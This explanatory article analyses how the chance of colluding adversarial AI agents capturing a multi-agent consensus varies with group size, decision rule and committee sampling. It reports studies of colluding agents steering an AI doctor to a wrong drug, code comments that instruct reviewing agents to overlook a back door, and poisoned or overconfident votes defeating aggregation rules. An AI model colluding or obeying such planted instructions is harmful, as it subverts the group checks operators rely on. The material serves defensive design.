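# How the risk of an adversarial majority changes with the number of agents admitted to a multi-agent consensus

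## What an authorised agent group is and how colluders take it over

A multi-agent consensus is a result that several AI agents produce together. They may vote on an answer, negotiate until they agree, or pool what each has learned into one model. Someone, usually the system's operator, decides which agents may take part, and these n agents form the authorised group. An adversarial agent is a member that pursues a goal opposed to the group's task. One such member among many may do little harm, but if enough of them act together, they decide the result whatever the honest members do. The number needed depends on the decision rule, and the chance that a group contains that many depends on its size, where its members come from and how the operator screens them.

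An authorised agent group has a close counterpart in blockchain engineering. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) uses the word "permissioned" for a system in which a computer needs an authority's permission to join and then usually has one vote. The membership list matters because, as Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023) point out in *Permissionless Consensus*, a rule that needs the agreement of two-thirds of the members has no clear meaning if nobody knows how many members there are, or if one member can pose as many.

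### Seven agents review a software change

Suppose seven AI agents read a proposed change to a program. Each votes to approve or reject it, and the change goes in if at least four approve.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) recommends requiring consensus among several independent reviewing agents before sign-off, because a single language model may silently approve a faulty change. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, launched its review product Bugbot with eight parallel passes over every change, each reading it in a different order. A majority vote then discarded any bug that only one pass had found (Kaplan, 2026, *Building a better Bugbot*). Cursor has since moved to an agent that decides for itself where to look. The eight passes were runs of Cursor's own system, so the vote was there to cancel random mistakes, which is easier than resisting members that deliberately vote for a wrong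 answer.

Suppose the change hides a back door and some of the seven reviewers want it approved. If there are four of them, they can approve it however the other three vote. The capture threshold, t, is the fraction of votes or weight that adversarial members need to control or block the result, and here it is four-sevenths. Two adversarial reviewers fall short of this threshold, but the change is still approved if two of the five honest reviewers miss the back door.

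A member that may behave arbitrarily is called "Byzantine". The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city, able to communicate only by messenger, with traitors among them. The loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, while "the traitors may do anything they wish", including lying, staying silent, or telling one colleague to attack and another to retreat. The story stands for malfunctioning computer parts, so the term covers faults as well as malice. The paper also observes that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither plan could be called bad. But in code review, honest reviewers may split because the back door is hard to see, and approving it is still the wrong decision.

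Colluders are adversarial agents that act together towards one outcome, whereas Byzantine members need not coordinate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines collusion as secret collaboration to get round a system's rules or objectives. It includes both explicit coordination, through messages or central control, and tacit coordination, through observation and imitation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cautions that it may be hard to say that simple systems intend to collude, and that the line between explicit and tacit collusion may not hold for agents that communicate very differently from people.

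Four reviewers controlled by one attacker do the same damage to a vote as four honest reviewers that fall for the same trick. *The End of Code Review* describes such a trick, in which a comment or variable name in the submitted code can instruct the reviewing agent to overlook a flaw.

Colluders can steer the group into adopting the result they prefer, or block it from reaching any usable result. The 1982 paper has a condition against each: a small number of traitors must not be able to make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, and all loyal generals must settle on the same plan. Under the four-of-seven rule, it takes four votes to approve the back door and four opponents to block a good change. If the operator requires unanimity instead, every honest reviewer would have to approve a back door, but any single agent could stop all work.

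In *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025) tested steering by having assistant agents recommend the same wrong drug to an AI doctor that was instructed to respect the majority opinion. Two colluders failed and four succeeded, on both language models tested. In one transcript, four assistants in turn praise hydroxyzine over the guideline drug for high blood pressure, and the doctor prescribes hydroxyzine. However, the comparison of two against four rests on single questions, and any departure from the guideline dose counted as harm. In the main test of 50 questions, a doctor agent that reasoned without instructions to follow the majority was also wrong in 98% of cases, so the results do not show how much the false majority influenced the doctor's answers.

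*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports experiments in which eight honest language-model agents had to agree on a number while one to four Byzantine agents interfered. A run counted as valid consensus only if all the honest agents ended on the same number and one of them had started with it. The Byzantine agents mostly blocked agreement, so that the groups ran out of time, and agreement on an invalid value was rare. However, the prompt told the Byzantine agents to prevent agreement, and agents told to push a particular number might have steered the groups more. A stalled group also doesn't prove an attack, since only 41.6% of the runs with no adversary ended in valid consensus.

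### The same problem when agents train a model together

Some groups combine their members' work instead of voting. In federated learning, many clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, train one model without handing over their data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical round. A server picks some clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains it on its own data and returns an update, which is the change that training made to the model. The server combines the updates, applies the result to the shared model and starts the next round.

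Servers usually combine updates by averaging them, which lets a single dishonest client move the result as far as it likes. Suppose nine clients report that a certain number in the model should rise by 1, and a tenth reports that it should fall by 99. The average is a fall of 9, so the tenth client alone has reversed the result. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, therefore study servers that replace the average with robust aggregation, a way of combining contributions that limits the pull of outliers. The median is a simple example, and in this case it would stay at a rise of 1. Most such rules assume that fewer than half of the contributions are Byzantine, so the risk of an adversarial majority applies here too, even though nobody votes.

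Federated learning has changed since these methods appeared. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new Google system, now used for the Android keyboard, in which phones upload encrypted training data and protected server hardware does the training. Phones in this system no longer submit model updates that they could falsify directly, though they could presumably still upload false data. Most work on Byzantine clients still analyses the older arrangement, in which phones submit the updates themselves.

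### Applicants, members and committees

"The number of agents" could mean the size of the applicant pool, the authorised group or the committee that makes a given decision. Here, n is the size of the authorised group. Suppose twenty agents apply to review changes to a software project. The operator tests them and rejects seven, which leaves an authorised group of thirteen, so n = 13. For each change, the system then draws a committee of seven at random from those thirteen.

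In phone-based federated learning, the gap between the size of the authorised group and the size of the committee is much wider. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) reports that Google's system had about 10 million devices active daily and up to 10,000 taking part at any one moment, and that a few hundred updates per round were enough for most models. A phone may have to be idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi to join a round, but these conditions avoid inconveniencing its owner and do nothing to keep out an attacker. Avent and colleagues put groups of organisations at 2 to 100 clients, each of which may take part in every round, so the committee can be the whole authorised group.

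Confusing these numbers can give an operator false confidence. If the authorised group grows from thirteen to thirteen hundred but seven agents still decide, and the adversarial share stays the same, those seven are about as easy to capture as before. Allouah and colleagues show how a sound group can produce a bad committee. If the server draws a single client per round, a Byzantine client has full control whenever it is drawn. In one of their experiments, 30 of 150 clients were Byzantine, well short of a majority, yet training over 500 rounds failed when the server drew fewer than 30 clients at a time. Over that many rounds, even an unlikely draw has many chances to occur.

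### Where the adversarial agents come from

Whether a larger group is safer depends on how adversaries get in, and there are three common ways to model that.

In the fixed-probability model, every member has the same chance of being adversarial, regardless of group size. The symbol p denotes both this chance and the actual fraction of members that are adversarial. The model suits an operator who takes agents from a market where some share of the products is compromised. As the group grows, it gains both adversarial and honest members, and the adversarial fraction settles near that chance. Adding members lowers the risk of capture if p is below the capture threshold and raises it if p is above. This assumes that members become adversarial independently, which may not hold for agents built on the same language model.

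An attacker may instead hold a fixed number of agents, say three stolen accounts, and be unable to get more. Each honest agent that joins then reduces the attacker's share of the group, so a larger group is safer. Allouah and colleagues reason this way when they assume that at most b of the n clients are Byzantine. However, the larger group is safer because the newcomers are honest. When Berdoz and colleagues kept eight honest agents and enlarged the group by adding Byzantine ones, growth made matters worse.

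The worst case for the operator is an attacker who sees the group and its rule before choosing how many agents to send. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) lets a single participant create as many identities as it likes, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. A larger group alone gives little protection here because the attacker can add agents as the group grows, so protection depends on the price of each extra place.

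An operator will often not know which of these models applies. Finding three adversarial agents among thirteen is consistent with all of them, but the appropriate response is different under each model.

### The two errors of an admission filter

An admission filter is any test that decides which applicants join the authorised group or stay in it. Its detection rate d is the fraction of adversarial applicants that it rejects, and its false exclusion rate e is the fraction of honest applicants that it rejects. Suppose that five of the twenty would-be reviewers are adversarial. A filter with d = 0.8 and e = 0.2 rejects four of those five and three of the fifteen honest agents. Thirteen reviewers remain, one of them adversarial, so the adversarial share falls from one in four to one in thirteen.

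Those three are unlikely to be a random selection. A filter can't observe motives directly, so it has to judge agents by what they do, and the most readily available sign of trouble is that an agent differs from the rest. Some honest agents differ too. A children's hospital that trains a model alongside general hospitals will send unusual updates because its patients are unusual. A reviewer that works by a different method may be the only one to object to a change because only it found the back door, but its voting record will look like that of a member trying to block changes. Bugbot's early voting step had a similar risk on a smaller scale, since a bug that only one pass had found could be a false alarm or a real bug that the others missed. Allouah and colleagues concede that robust aggregation may discard minority perspectives when it filters out outliers.

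Colluders, however, can look normal. The four assistants that recommended hydroxyzine agreed completely, so an honest fifth would have been the outlier.

An operator deciding how many agents to authorise can start with the decision rule, which determines how many colluders the group can tolerate. The operator can then use that number and an estimate of p to calculate the chance of an adversarial majority at each group size. This chance needs correcting for agents that turn adversarial together and for attackers who send in extra agents. The operator needs the corrected chance to choose a filter and decide how strict to make it. The next step is to count the honest but atypical agents that the filter rejects, and the last is to plant known adversaries in the group to test the estimates.

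## Working out how many colluders the decision rule can bear

The decision rule limits how many colluders a group of a given size can bear. The table gives this limit for eight common rules, where f is the number of colluders. The third column applies it to thirteen members, the number of code reviewers left after filtering in the earlier example. For the voting rules, the limits hold only if all honest members vote the same way.

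| Rule | Members needed to bear f colluders | Colluders that 13 members can bear | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | No number is enough | 0 | One member can cancel out everyone else's contribution |
| Simple majority | 2f + 1 | 6 | Honest votes must outnumber the colluders' votes |
| Two-thirds quorum | 3f | 4 | Colluders with over a third of the votes can block every decision |
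| Byzantine agreement without signatures | 3f + 1 | 4 | A traitor can tell different members different things |
| Median | 2f + 1 | 6 | The middle value is sure to lie in the honest range only if most members are honest |
| Trimmed mean | 2f + 1 | 6 | The rule must cut f values from each end and have at least one left |
| Krum | 2f + 3 | 5 | Each update's score must count at least one honest neighbour |
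| Bulyan | 4f + 3 | 2 | Honest updates must still be a majority after a first round of selection |

### Votes that a trusted party counts

A simple majority of the thirteen reviewers is seven, so six colluders lose to seven honest members who agree. A two-thirds quorum raises the approval threshold to nine votes. Colluders then need nine members to force a back door through, but five can block every good change, because only eight honest reviewers remain. The higher quorum suits decisions where a wrong approval would do more harm than a delay.

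Both rules assume that a trusted party, such as the operator's server, receives each vote and counts it once. In groups without such a party, members send messages to each other and each works out the result for itself. A colluder can then tell one member "approve" and another "reject", which lowers the number of colluders the group can tolerate from just under half of its members to just under a third.

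### Why three generals cannot agree when one is a traitor

In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed that three processors cannot tolerate a faulty one among them, though engineers had generally assumed they could. Lamport and colleagues later retold the argument with generals. A commander sends "attack" or "retreat" to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. Loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey his order.

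Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because a loyal commander told him to.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2, who truthfully passes on what he heard. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so he attacks again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the order he received directly, so he retreats, and the two loyal lieutenants have done opposite things.

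The paper warns readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, although the result is correct. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* contains a rigorous proof. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives another, which makes two copies of each of the three processes and connects all six in a ring. Neighbours in the ring receive the same messages as they would in a group of three with one traitor, so any proposed procedure leads to a contradiction.

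The result extends to larger groups. Suppose six generals had a procedure that coped with two traitors. Three generals could each act as two of the six, and one traitor among the three would control only two of the six. The three would then have a way to cope with one traitor, which is impossible, so the procedure for six cannot exist. The same argument shows that no group of 3f or fewer generals can cope with f traitors.

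Adding a fourth general is enough to tolerate one liar. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant repeats it to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three reports he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports and one false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three reports and make the same choice.

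This protection takes many messages. Four generals need nine to pass on one order. Seven generals coping with two traitors need 156, because they must cross-check each report the way four generals cross-check an order. Lamport and colleagues prove that the bound still holds when the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, so agents that negotiate a number can't tolerate more colluders by settling for close values.

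Because tolerating f adversaries requires at least 3f + 1 agents, tolerance rises in steps. Groups of four, five and six all tolerate one adversary, and a group of seven tolerates two. Expanding from four agents to six therefore adds two places that an adversary might fill without increasing tolerance. The next sizes that increase it are ten and thirteen.

The same arithmetic explains the two-thirds quorum in groups without a trusted counter. If up to two of seven agents are traitors, those two might stay silent, so five votes must be enough for a decision. Any two sets of five share at least three agents, and at least one of those three is honest. An honest agent won't vote for two conflicting decisions, so the group cannot make both. With six agents and two traitors, four votes would have to be enough, and two sets of four may share only the two traitors, who can vote for both decisions.

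If signatures cannot be forged, 2f + 1 processors are enough, according to Pease and colleagues. A commander who signs two different orders exposes himself as soon as the lieutenants compare them. The 1982 paper gives a signed procedure that delivers one order consistently in a group of any size, whatever the number of traitors. But if the members then vote on what they have received, honest votes still have to outnumber the others, because a signature proves which agent sent a verdict but not that the verdict is honest.

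An operator who runs the server that collects the votes can therefore use the majority row of the table. The one-third bound applies when agents exchange unsigned messages and have no trusted counter.

### How rules for model updates limit a colluder's pull

A plain average cannot tolerate even one colluder, as the earlier example of ten clients showed. A colluder that knows the other n − 1 updates can set the exact result by sending n times its target minus the sum of those updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that any weighted average has the same weakness. Giving a suspect a smaller weight does not help, because the suspect can send a proportionally larger update.

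Even if a server rejects huge updates, colluders can do damage with ordinary-looking ones. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a simple model to recognise handwritten digits on 40 machines. Two had reversed labels, so they learned to call a 0 a 9 and a 1 an 8. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% when the server averaged the machines' updates. It was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

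Both of these rules treat each number in the model separately. The median takes the middle of the clients' proposed values. If more than half of the clients are honest, that middle value lies within the range of the honest values. The trimmed mean discards the same fixed fraction of values from the top and the bottom, then averages the rest. That fraction must be at least as large as the adversarial share, so the operator needs an upper estimate of the share before training starts. Yin and colleagues point out that too high an estimate can make the result less accurate, whereas the median needs no estimate.

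Neither rule can work once half the members are adversarial, and no other rule can guarantee a good result. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) proves this with two equal camps. Suppose five clients say the right value is −1 and five say it is +1. Either camp could be honest, so an answer near either value could be badly wrong.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates and picks one. Two colluders can defeat the more obvious rule of picking the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose five honest clients propose 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. One colluder proposes 100, which pulls the average far from the honest values. The other proposes 17.5, which is exactly the new average of all seven. The average always has the smallest total squared distance to a set of points, so the server picks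 17.5.

Krum scores each update using only the distances to its nearest n − f − 2 neighbours. With seven clients, two of them colluding, that means three neighbours. The honest value 1.0 has three very close neighbours and scores 0.06, while 17.5 scores about 807, so Krum picks an honest value. The colluders cannot fill all the counted places as long as n − f − 2 is greater than f, so Krum needs at least 2f + 3 members. The proof also requires honest updates to vary little compared with the size of the true update, so having enough members is not sufficient for the guarantee.

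Distance between updates is a weak test for colluders in large models. Suppose an update contains a million numbers, and honest clients typically differ from the honest average by 0.01 on each. Across all the numbers, these differences put two honest updates about 14 apart. A colluder that copies the honest average but shifts one number by 5 lies only about 11 from each honest update, so its update looks more typical than the honest ones. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) argues that it is therefore not enough to prove that training will settle on some model, and proposes Bulyan as a stricter rule.

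*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes Bulyan's two stages. Bulyan first uses Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f − 2 updates. Then, for each number in the model, it takes the median of these updates and averages the n − 4f − 2 closest to it. With thirteen clients and two colluders, the first stage keeps seven updates and the second averages three. Even if both colluders' updates pass the first stage, five honest updates outnumber them. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 clients to guarantee this majority, so a group of thirteen tolerates two colluders under Bulyan and five under Krum.

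Even below these limits, colluders can shift the result. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for testing such rules, includes a small example. For one number in the model, three honest clients propose 1, 4 and 7, and an adversary proposes −4. The trimmed mean drops −4 and 7 and averages the rest to get 2.5. The honest average is 4, and a plain average of all four proposals would be 2. The rule keeps the result within the honest range, but it removes only a quarter of the adversary's effect on the average and also discards an honest value.

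The error that colluders can cause grows quickly as their number nears half the clients. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that with f colluders among n clients, no rule can guarantee a squared error in the combined update below f/(n − 2f) times the variance of the honest updates, which is their average squared distance from the honest average. For thirteen clients, this multiplier is about 0.09 with one colluder, 0.8 with four and 6 with six. The paper proposes replacing each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, itself included, before applying a rule such as the median or Krum. This brings the guaranteed error within a constant factor of the lower bound, so it still depends on how much the honest clients differ.

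### When honest members disagree

Lamport and colleagues point out that when engineers use majority voting to make a computer system reliable, they assume that all working processors give the same output. Honest AI agents may give different outputs, so colluders often don't need a majority of their own. In the earlier example of seven reviewers, two colluders could win if two honest reviewers missed the back door.

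The effect is easy to calculate for a choice between two options. Let p be the adversarial share of the group and q the probability that an honest member is right. The expected share of votes for the right option is (1 − p)q. The wrong option gets all of the colluders' votes and the mistaken honest ones, which come to p + (1 − p)(1 − q). The wrong option is ahead when

p > (2q − 1) / (2q).

| Probability that an honest member is right (q) | Adversarial share above which colluders win | Colluders that 13 members can bear |
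|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 6 |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 4 |
| 0.6 | 16.7% | 2 |

If fifteen honest agents split nine to six in favour of the right answer, four colluders can join the six and make the wrong answer win by ten votes to nine. The colluders make up only 21% of the nineteen voters. If the fifteen had been unanimous, outvoting them would have taken sixteen colluders.

These figures compare expected numbers of votes. In any one vote, more honest members than expected may be wrong, so a smaller group of colluders can still win by luck. Working out how likely that is requires a probability calculation.

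An operator can estimate q by giving trusted agents decisions with known answers, but these must be as hard as the cases an attacker would choose. If reviewers are right about 95% of ordinary changes, the threshold appears to be 47%. But if they recognise a well-hidden back door only 60% of the time, the threshold for that attack is 16.7%.

When the most popular answer wins, more options can help the honest members if their mistakes are scattered. In the best case, no honest member chooses the colluders' answer, and the colluders need p to exceed q/(1 + q) to win. This threshold is 37.5% when q is 0.6. Colluders can lower it by backing the honest members' most common wrong answer.

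Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Inference*, reach a similar conclusion for models that report probabilities. Each client's model gives a probability for every possible answer, and a server averages these and picks the answer with the highest average. Some clients, but fewer than half, may send false probabilities. Replacing the plain average with a robust rule such as the trimmed mean keeps the server's estimate close to the average of the honest clients' probabilities, but a close estimate can still produce the wrong decision. If the honest average gives one answer 50% and another 49%, an error of one percentage point on each can reverse their order.

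The main theorem therefore uses two quantities besides the fraction of corrupted clients. The margin is the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable answers in the honest average. The dissimilarity is the standard deviation of the clients' honest probabilities for the answer on which they differ most. When the server uses the trimmed mean, corrupted clients cannot change the decision if the margin is large enough compared with the dissimilarity.

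For seventeen clients, the formula requires a margin of about 1.8 times the dissimilarity if one client is corrupted, and about 5.6 times if four are. With a dissimilarity of 10 percentage points, the leading answer must be about 18 points ahead in the first case and 56 in the second. This is a worst-case guarantee, so many closer decisions would survive a real attack. But even with four of seventeen clients corrupted, well under half, the guarantee covers only decisions on which the honest models nearly agree.

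Dhasade and colleagues also tested a small neural network that learns to combine the clients' answers. With four of seventeen clients corrupted, its accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks was 47.4% on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories. Training it against simulated attacks and adding a trimmed mean raised this to 68.0% with the same number of colluders. An operator may therefore be able to gain a good deal of accuracy by improving the rule before changing the size of the group.

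### When votes carry different weights

Some groups give certain members more weight, perhaps because they have been more accurate in the past or hold more data. The capture threshold then applies to weight, not to the number of members. Suppose two of seven reviewers have three votes each and the other five have one each. The first two hold six of the eleven votes, so an attacker can control every decision by capturing them, but not by capturing the other five.

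The operator can find how many members an attacker needs by ranking them by weight and adding the weights from largest to smallest until the total passes the threshold. Dhasade and colleagues note that the analysis of margins and dissimilarity also applies to weighted averages, once the server rescales each client's answer by its weight.

Weighting can also make a group seem to tolerate far more faulty members than the one-third bound allows. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) weight each language-model agent's answer by an estimate of its confidence. They report groups of seven that answered correctly with six faulty members. But each task had only ten questions, which they chose because strong models tend to get them right and weak models tend to get them wrong. In their pilot experiments, the faulty agents were weaker models, which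 make mistakes but don't try to defeat the weighting.

The source of the confidence estimate also made a large difference. On a task about judging whether requests are safe, a group in which every agent could communicate with every other was right in all ten rounds when the estimate came from the models' internal activity, but in only three when the agents stated their own confidence. The rule picks the answer with the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties, so if agents state their own confidence, one colluder that claims 100% can beat six honest agents that each claim 95%.

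## Calculating the chance of an adversarial majority at each group size

The decision rule determines how many adversarial members a group can tolerate. The chance that a group contains more than that depends on its size and on the adversarial share p. This chance is simplest to calculate under the fixed-probability model with independent members. If members tend to turn adversarial together, the figures below understate the risk.

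### The chance for a small group

Suppose five reviewers decide by majority and p is 0.2. Adversaries have a majority if three, four or five of the reviewers are adversarial. The chance that three particular reviewers are adversarial and the other two honest is 0.2^3 × 0.8^2, or 0.512%. There are ten ways to pick the three, so the chance of exactly three adversaries is 5.12%. The chance of exactly four is 0.64% and the chance of five is 0.03%, so the total chance of an adversarial majority is 5.8%.

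The same steps work for any group. The chance that at least k of n members are adversarial is the sum, for every j from k to n, of

C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. Statisticians call this sum the upper tail of the binomial distribution, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. For a strict majority of adversaries it gives these figures:

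| Adversarial share (p) | 5 members | 11 members | 21 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.10% |
| 0.4 | 31.7% | 24.7% | 17.4% |
| 0.6 | 68.3% | 75.3% | 82.6% |

More members make the group safer in the top two rows and more dangerous in the bottom one. When two members join a group of five, they can change which side holds the majority only if that side led by one member. At p = 0.2, there is a 3.3% chance that the group had exactly three adversaries and both newcomers are honest, which returns the majority to the honest members. There is a 0.8% chance that it had exactly two adversaries and both newcomers are adversarial, which gives adversaries the majority. The risk therefore drops by about 2.5 percentage points, from 5.8% to 3.3%. For any odd group size, the first kind of change is (1 − p)/p times as likely as the second, so adding two members reduces the risk when p is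 below one half and makes no difference when p is exactly one half.

In an even-sized group, a tied vote blocks a change. Six reviewers need four votes to approve a change, so three adversaries can block every good one. At p = 0.2, the chance of four or more adversaries is only 1.7%, but the chance of at least three is 9.9%. Compared with a group of five or seven, a group of six is less likely to have enough adversaries to approve a bad change but more likely to have enough to block a good one.

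### How quickly the risk falls as the group grows

A simple upper bound shows what drives these numbers. If p is below the capture threshold t, the chance that the adversarial fraction of the group reaches t is at most

exp(−n D(t, p)), where D(t, p) = t ln(t/p) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − p)).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here measures how surprising a group with an adversarial fraction of t would be if the true adversarial share were p. It is zero when t equals p and grows as they move apart.

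The bound comes from comparing two markets for agents, one with an adversarial share of p and the other with a larger share, t. A particular line-up with k adversaries has probability p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) in the p market and t^k (1 − t)^(n − k) in the t market. The ratio of the first probability to the second falls as k rises. Captured groups have at least tn adversaries, so their ratio is largest when k is tn, where it equals exp(−n D(t, p)). Each captured line-up is therefore at most exp(−n D(t, p)) times as likely in the p market as in the t market. The total probability of the captured line-ups is at most 1 in the t market, so it is at most exp(−n D(t, p)) in the p market.

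The risk of capture thus falls exponentially with n when p is below t. When p is above t, the chance of escaping capture falls exponentially instead, so the risk approaches 1. For majority voting at p = 0.2, D is 0.223, and each added member multiplies the bound by 0.8. The table below shows roughly how many extra members are needed to cut the bound to a tenth.

| Adversarial share (p) | Threshold of one half | Threshold of one third |
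|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 47 |
| 0.3 | 26 | 888 |
| 0.4 | 113 | Extra members add to the risk |

The gap between p and t matters most. For majority voting, D is close to twice the square of that gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of members the operator needs. The risk is therefore sensitive to errors in the estimate of p. A group of 21 has a 0.10% risk if p is 0.2, but 2.6% if p is actually 0.3 and 17.4% if it is 0.4.

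The bound overstates the risk. With 21 members, p = 0.2 and t = 11/21 (the smallest majority), it gives 0.45%, while the exact figure is 0.097%. *How to generate a fault-resilient network at a lower cost* (Mozeika, Jalalzai and Pawlowski, 2023) uses a sharper version that also divides by a quantity proportional to the square root of n. For the same example, this version gives 0.102%, and the paper's matching lower bound gives 0.070%. An operator can calculate the exact sum for a group this small. The bounds are more useful for large groups, or for finding the group size needed for an acceptable risk.

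### The same thirteen members under different rules

A group of thirteen can tolerate from zero to six adversaries, depending on the rule. At p = 0.2, the risk of exceeding the limit differs greatly from one rule to another.

| Rule | Adversaries that 13 members can bear | Chance of more than that |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | 94.5% |
| Bulyan | 2 | 49.8% |
| Byzantine agreement without signatures | 4 | 9.9% |
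| Krum | 5 | 3.0% |
| Simple majority, median or trimmed mean | 6 | 0.7% |

The rules that combine model updates lose their guarantee when the limit is exceeded, although a given attack may still fail. Half of all groups of thirteen drawn from this market would fall outside Bulyan's stronger guarantee, so an operator who wants that guarantee needs a larger group or a source with a smaller share of adversarial agents.

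When members exchange unsigned messages without a trusted counter, the 3f + 1 rule makes the risk follow a sawtooth. These are the figures at p = 0.2:

| Members (n) | Adversaries the group can bear | Chance of more than that |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 18.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 6 | 1 | 34.5% |
| 7 | 2 | 14.8% |
| 8 | 2 | 20.3% |
| 9 | 2 | 26.2% |
| 10 | 3 | 12.1% |

Going from four members to six almost doubles the risk, so an operator should choose from the sizes 4, 7, 10, 13 and so on. Even at those sizes the risk falls slowly, because 0.2 is not far below one third. It is still 9.9% with thirteen members and 8.2% with sixteen. If the operator can use a trusted server to count the votes, five members have a lower risk than sixteen without one.

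### When honest members also make mistakes

The figures so far assume that honest members always vote the right way. If they are right only with probability q, the wrong option's expected share of the votes is w = p + (1 − p)(1 − q), as before. If members make their mistakes independently, the operator can replace p with w in the binomial sum. If p is 0.2 and honest members are right 75% of the time, w is 0.4, and the chance that the wrong option wins is 31.7% with five members and 17.4% with 21. If, with the same p, honest members are right only half the time about a well-hidden back door, w is 0.6, and a larger group is more likely than a smaller one to approve the back door.

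The earlier comparison of expected votes ignored random variation in how many honest members err. By that measure, a group of thirteen can tolerate four colluders if its honest members are right 80% of the time. But four colluders win if at least three of the nine honest members err, which has a 26.2% chance of happening. Two colluders need at least five of eleven honest members to err, which has a chance of just over 5%. An operator who wants the wrong option to win less than 5% of the time can therefore tolerate only one colluder.

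### Committees drawn from a finite group

When a system draws a committee from a group with a fixed number of adversaries, the draws affect each other. Each adversary that goes onto the committee leaves one fewer in the pool. Suppose f of the n members of the authorised group are adversarial and the system picks m members at random. The chance that exactly k of them are adversarial is

C(f, k) × C(n − f, m − k) / C(n, m).

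The numerator counts the committees with k adversaries and m − k honest members, and the denominator counts all possible committees. These probabilities form the hypergeometric distribution, and the risk is the sum of its terms from the capture number upwards.

If four of the thirteen reviewers are adversarial, they cannot form a majority of the whole group. But if a random committee of seven decides each change, they hold a majority whenever all four are on it. That is true of 84 of the 1,716 possible committees, a chance of 4.9%. The binomial sum with p = 4/13 would give 13.6%, almost three times as much, because it ignores that each adversary chosen leaves fewer to choose for the remaining seats.

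The difference nearly disappears in a large group. With 400 adversaries among 1,300 reviewers, both formulas give a 13.6% chance that adversaries capture a committee of seven. Enlarging the group a hundredfold at the same adversarial share has therefore made the committee easier to capture. Allouah and colleagues cite a result that the two formulas never differ by more than (m − 1)/(n − 1). The exponential bound holds for both formulas, with m in place of n.

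Most work on committee sizes comes from blockchain research. In a simple blockchain, every computer checks every transaction, so adding computers doesn't increase capacity. A "sharded" blockchain divides the computers into committees, each responsible for one part of the ledger. Smaller committees are faster but easier for an adversary to control.

In *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding*, Dang, Dinh and colleagues (2018) calculated the committee size needed when a quarter of all computers are adversarial and the chance of a bad committee must be at most 2^−20, about one in a million. Each committee needs more than 600 members with a threshold of one third, but only 80 with a threshold of one half. Their system reaches the higher threshold by equipping each computer with protected hardware that logs its messages, which prevents it from sending conflicting messages to different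 members. The exponential bound explains most of the difference in size, because at p = 0.25, D is 0.144 for a threshold of one half and 0.017 for one third, a ratio of about eight.

Dang and colleagues also describe a consortium of 400 financial institutions, 100 of which collude, divided into four committees of 100. Each committee has 25 colluders on average and can tolerate 33 under the one-third rule. The hypergeometric formula gives each committee a 1.3% chance of exceeding that limit, and the chance that at least one of the four exceeds it is higher. If protected hardware raised the limit to 49, the chance for each committee would be below one in a billion.

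These calculations hold only if the draw is truly random and the attacker cannot repeat it. An attacker that could keep redrawing the committee of seven reviewers would have a better than even chance of getting an adversarial majority within fourteen attempts. In the design by Dang and colleagues, the protected hardware generates one random number per period to determine the committees, so an attacker cannot discard an unfavourable number and ask for another.

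Members may also turn adversarial after the draw. *An Efficient and Robust Committee Structure for Sharding Blockchain* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker that chooses a committee and needs several rounds to corrupt its members. An earlier system, RapidChain, moved only a fixed number of computers between committees each round. Zhang and colleagues object that most of the targeted members would still be together when the corruption took effect. In their scheme, each computer has a fixed chance of reassignment every round, so a constant fraction of each committee moves on average.

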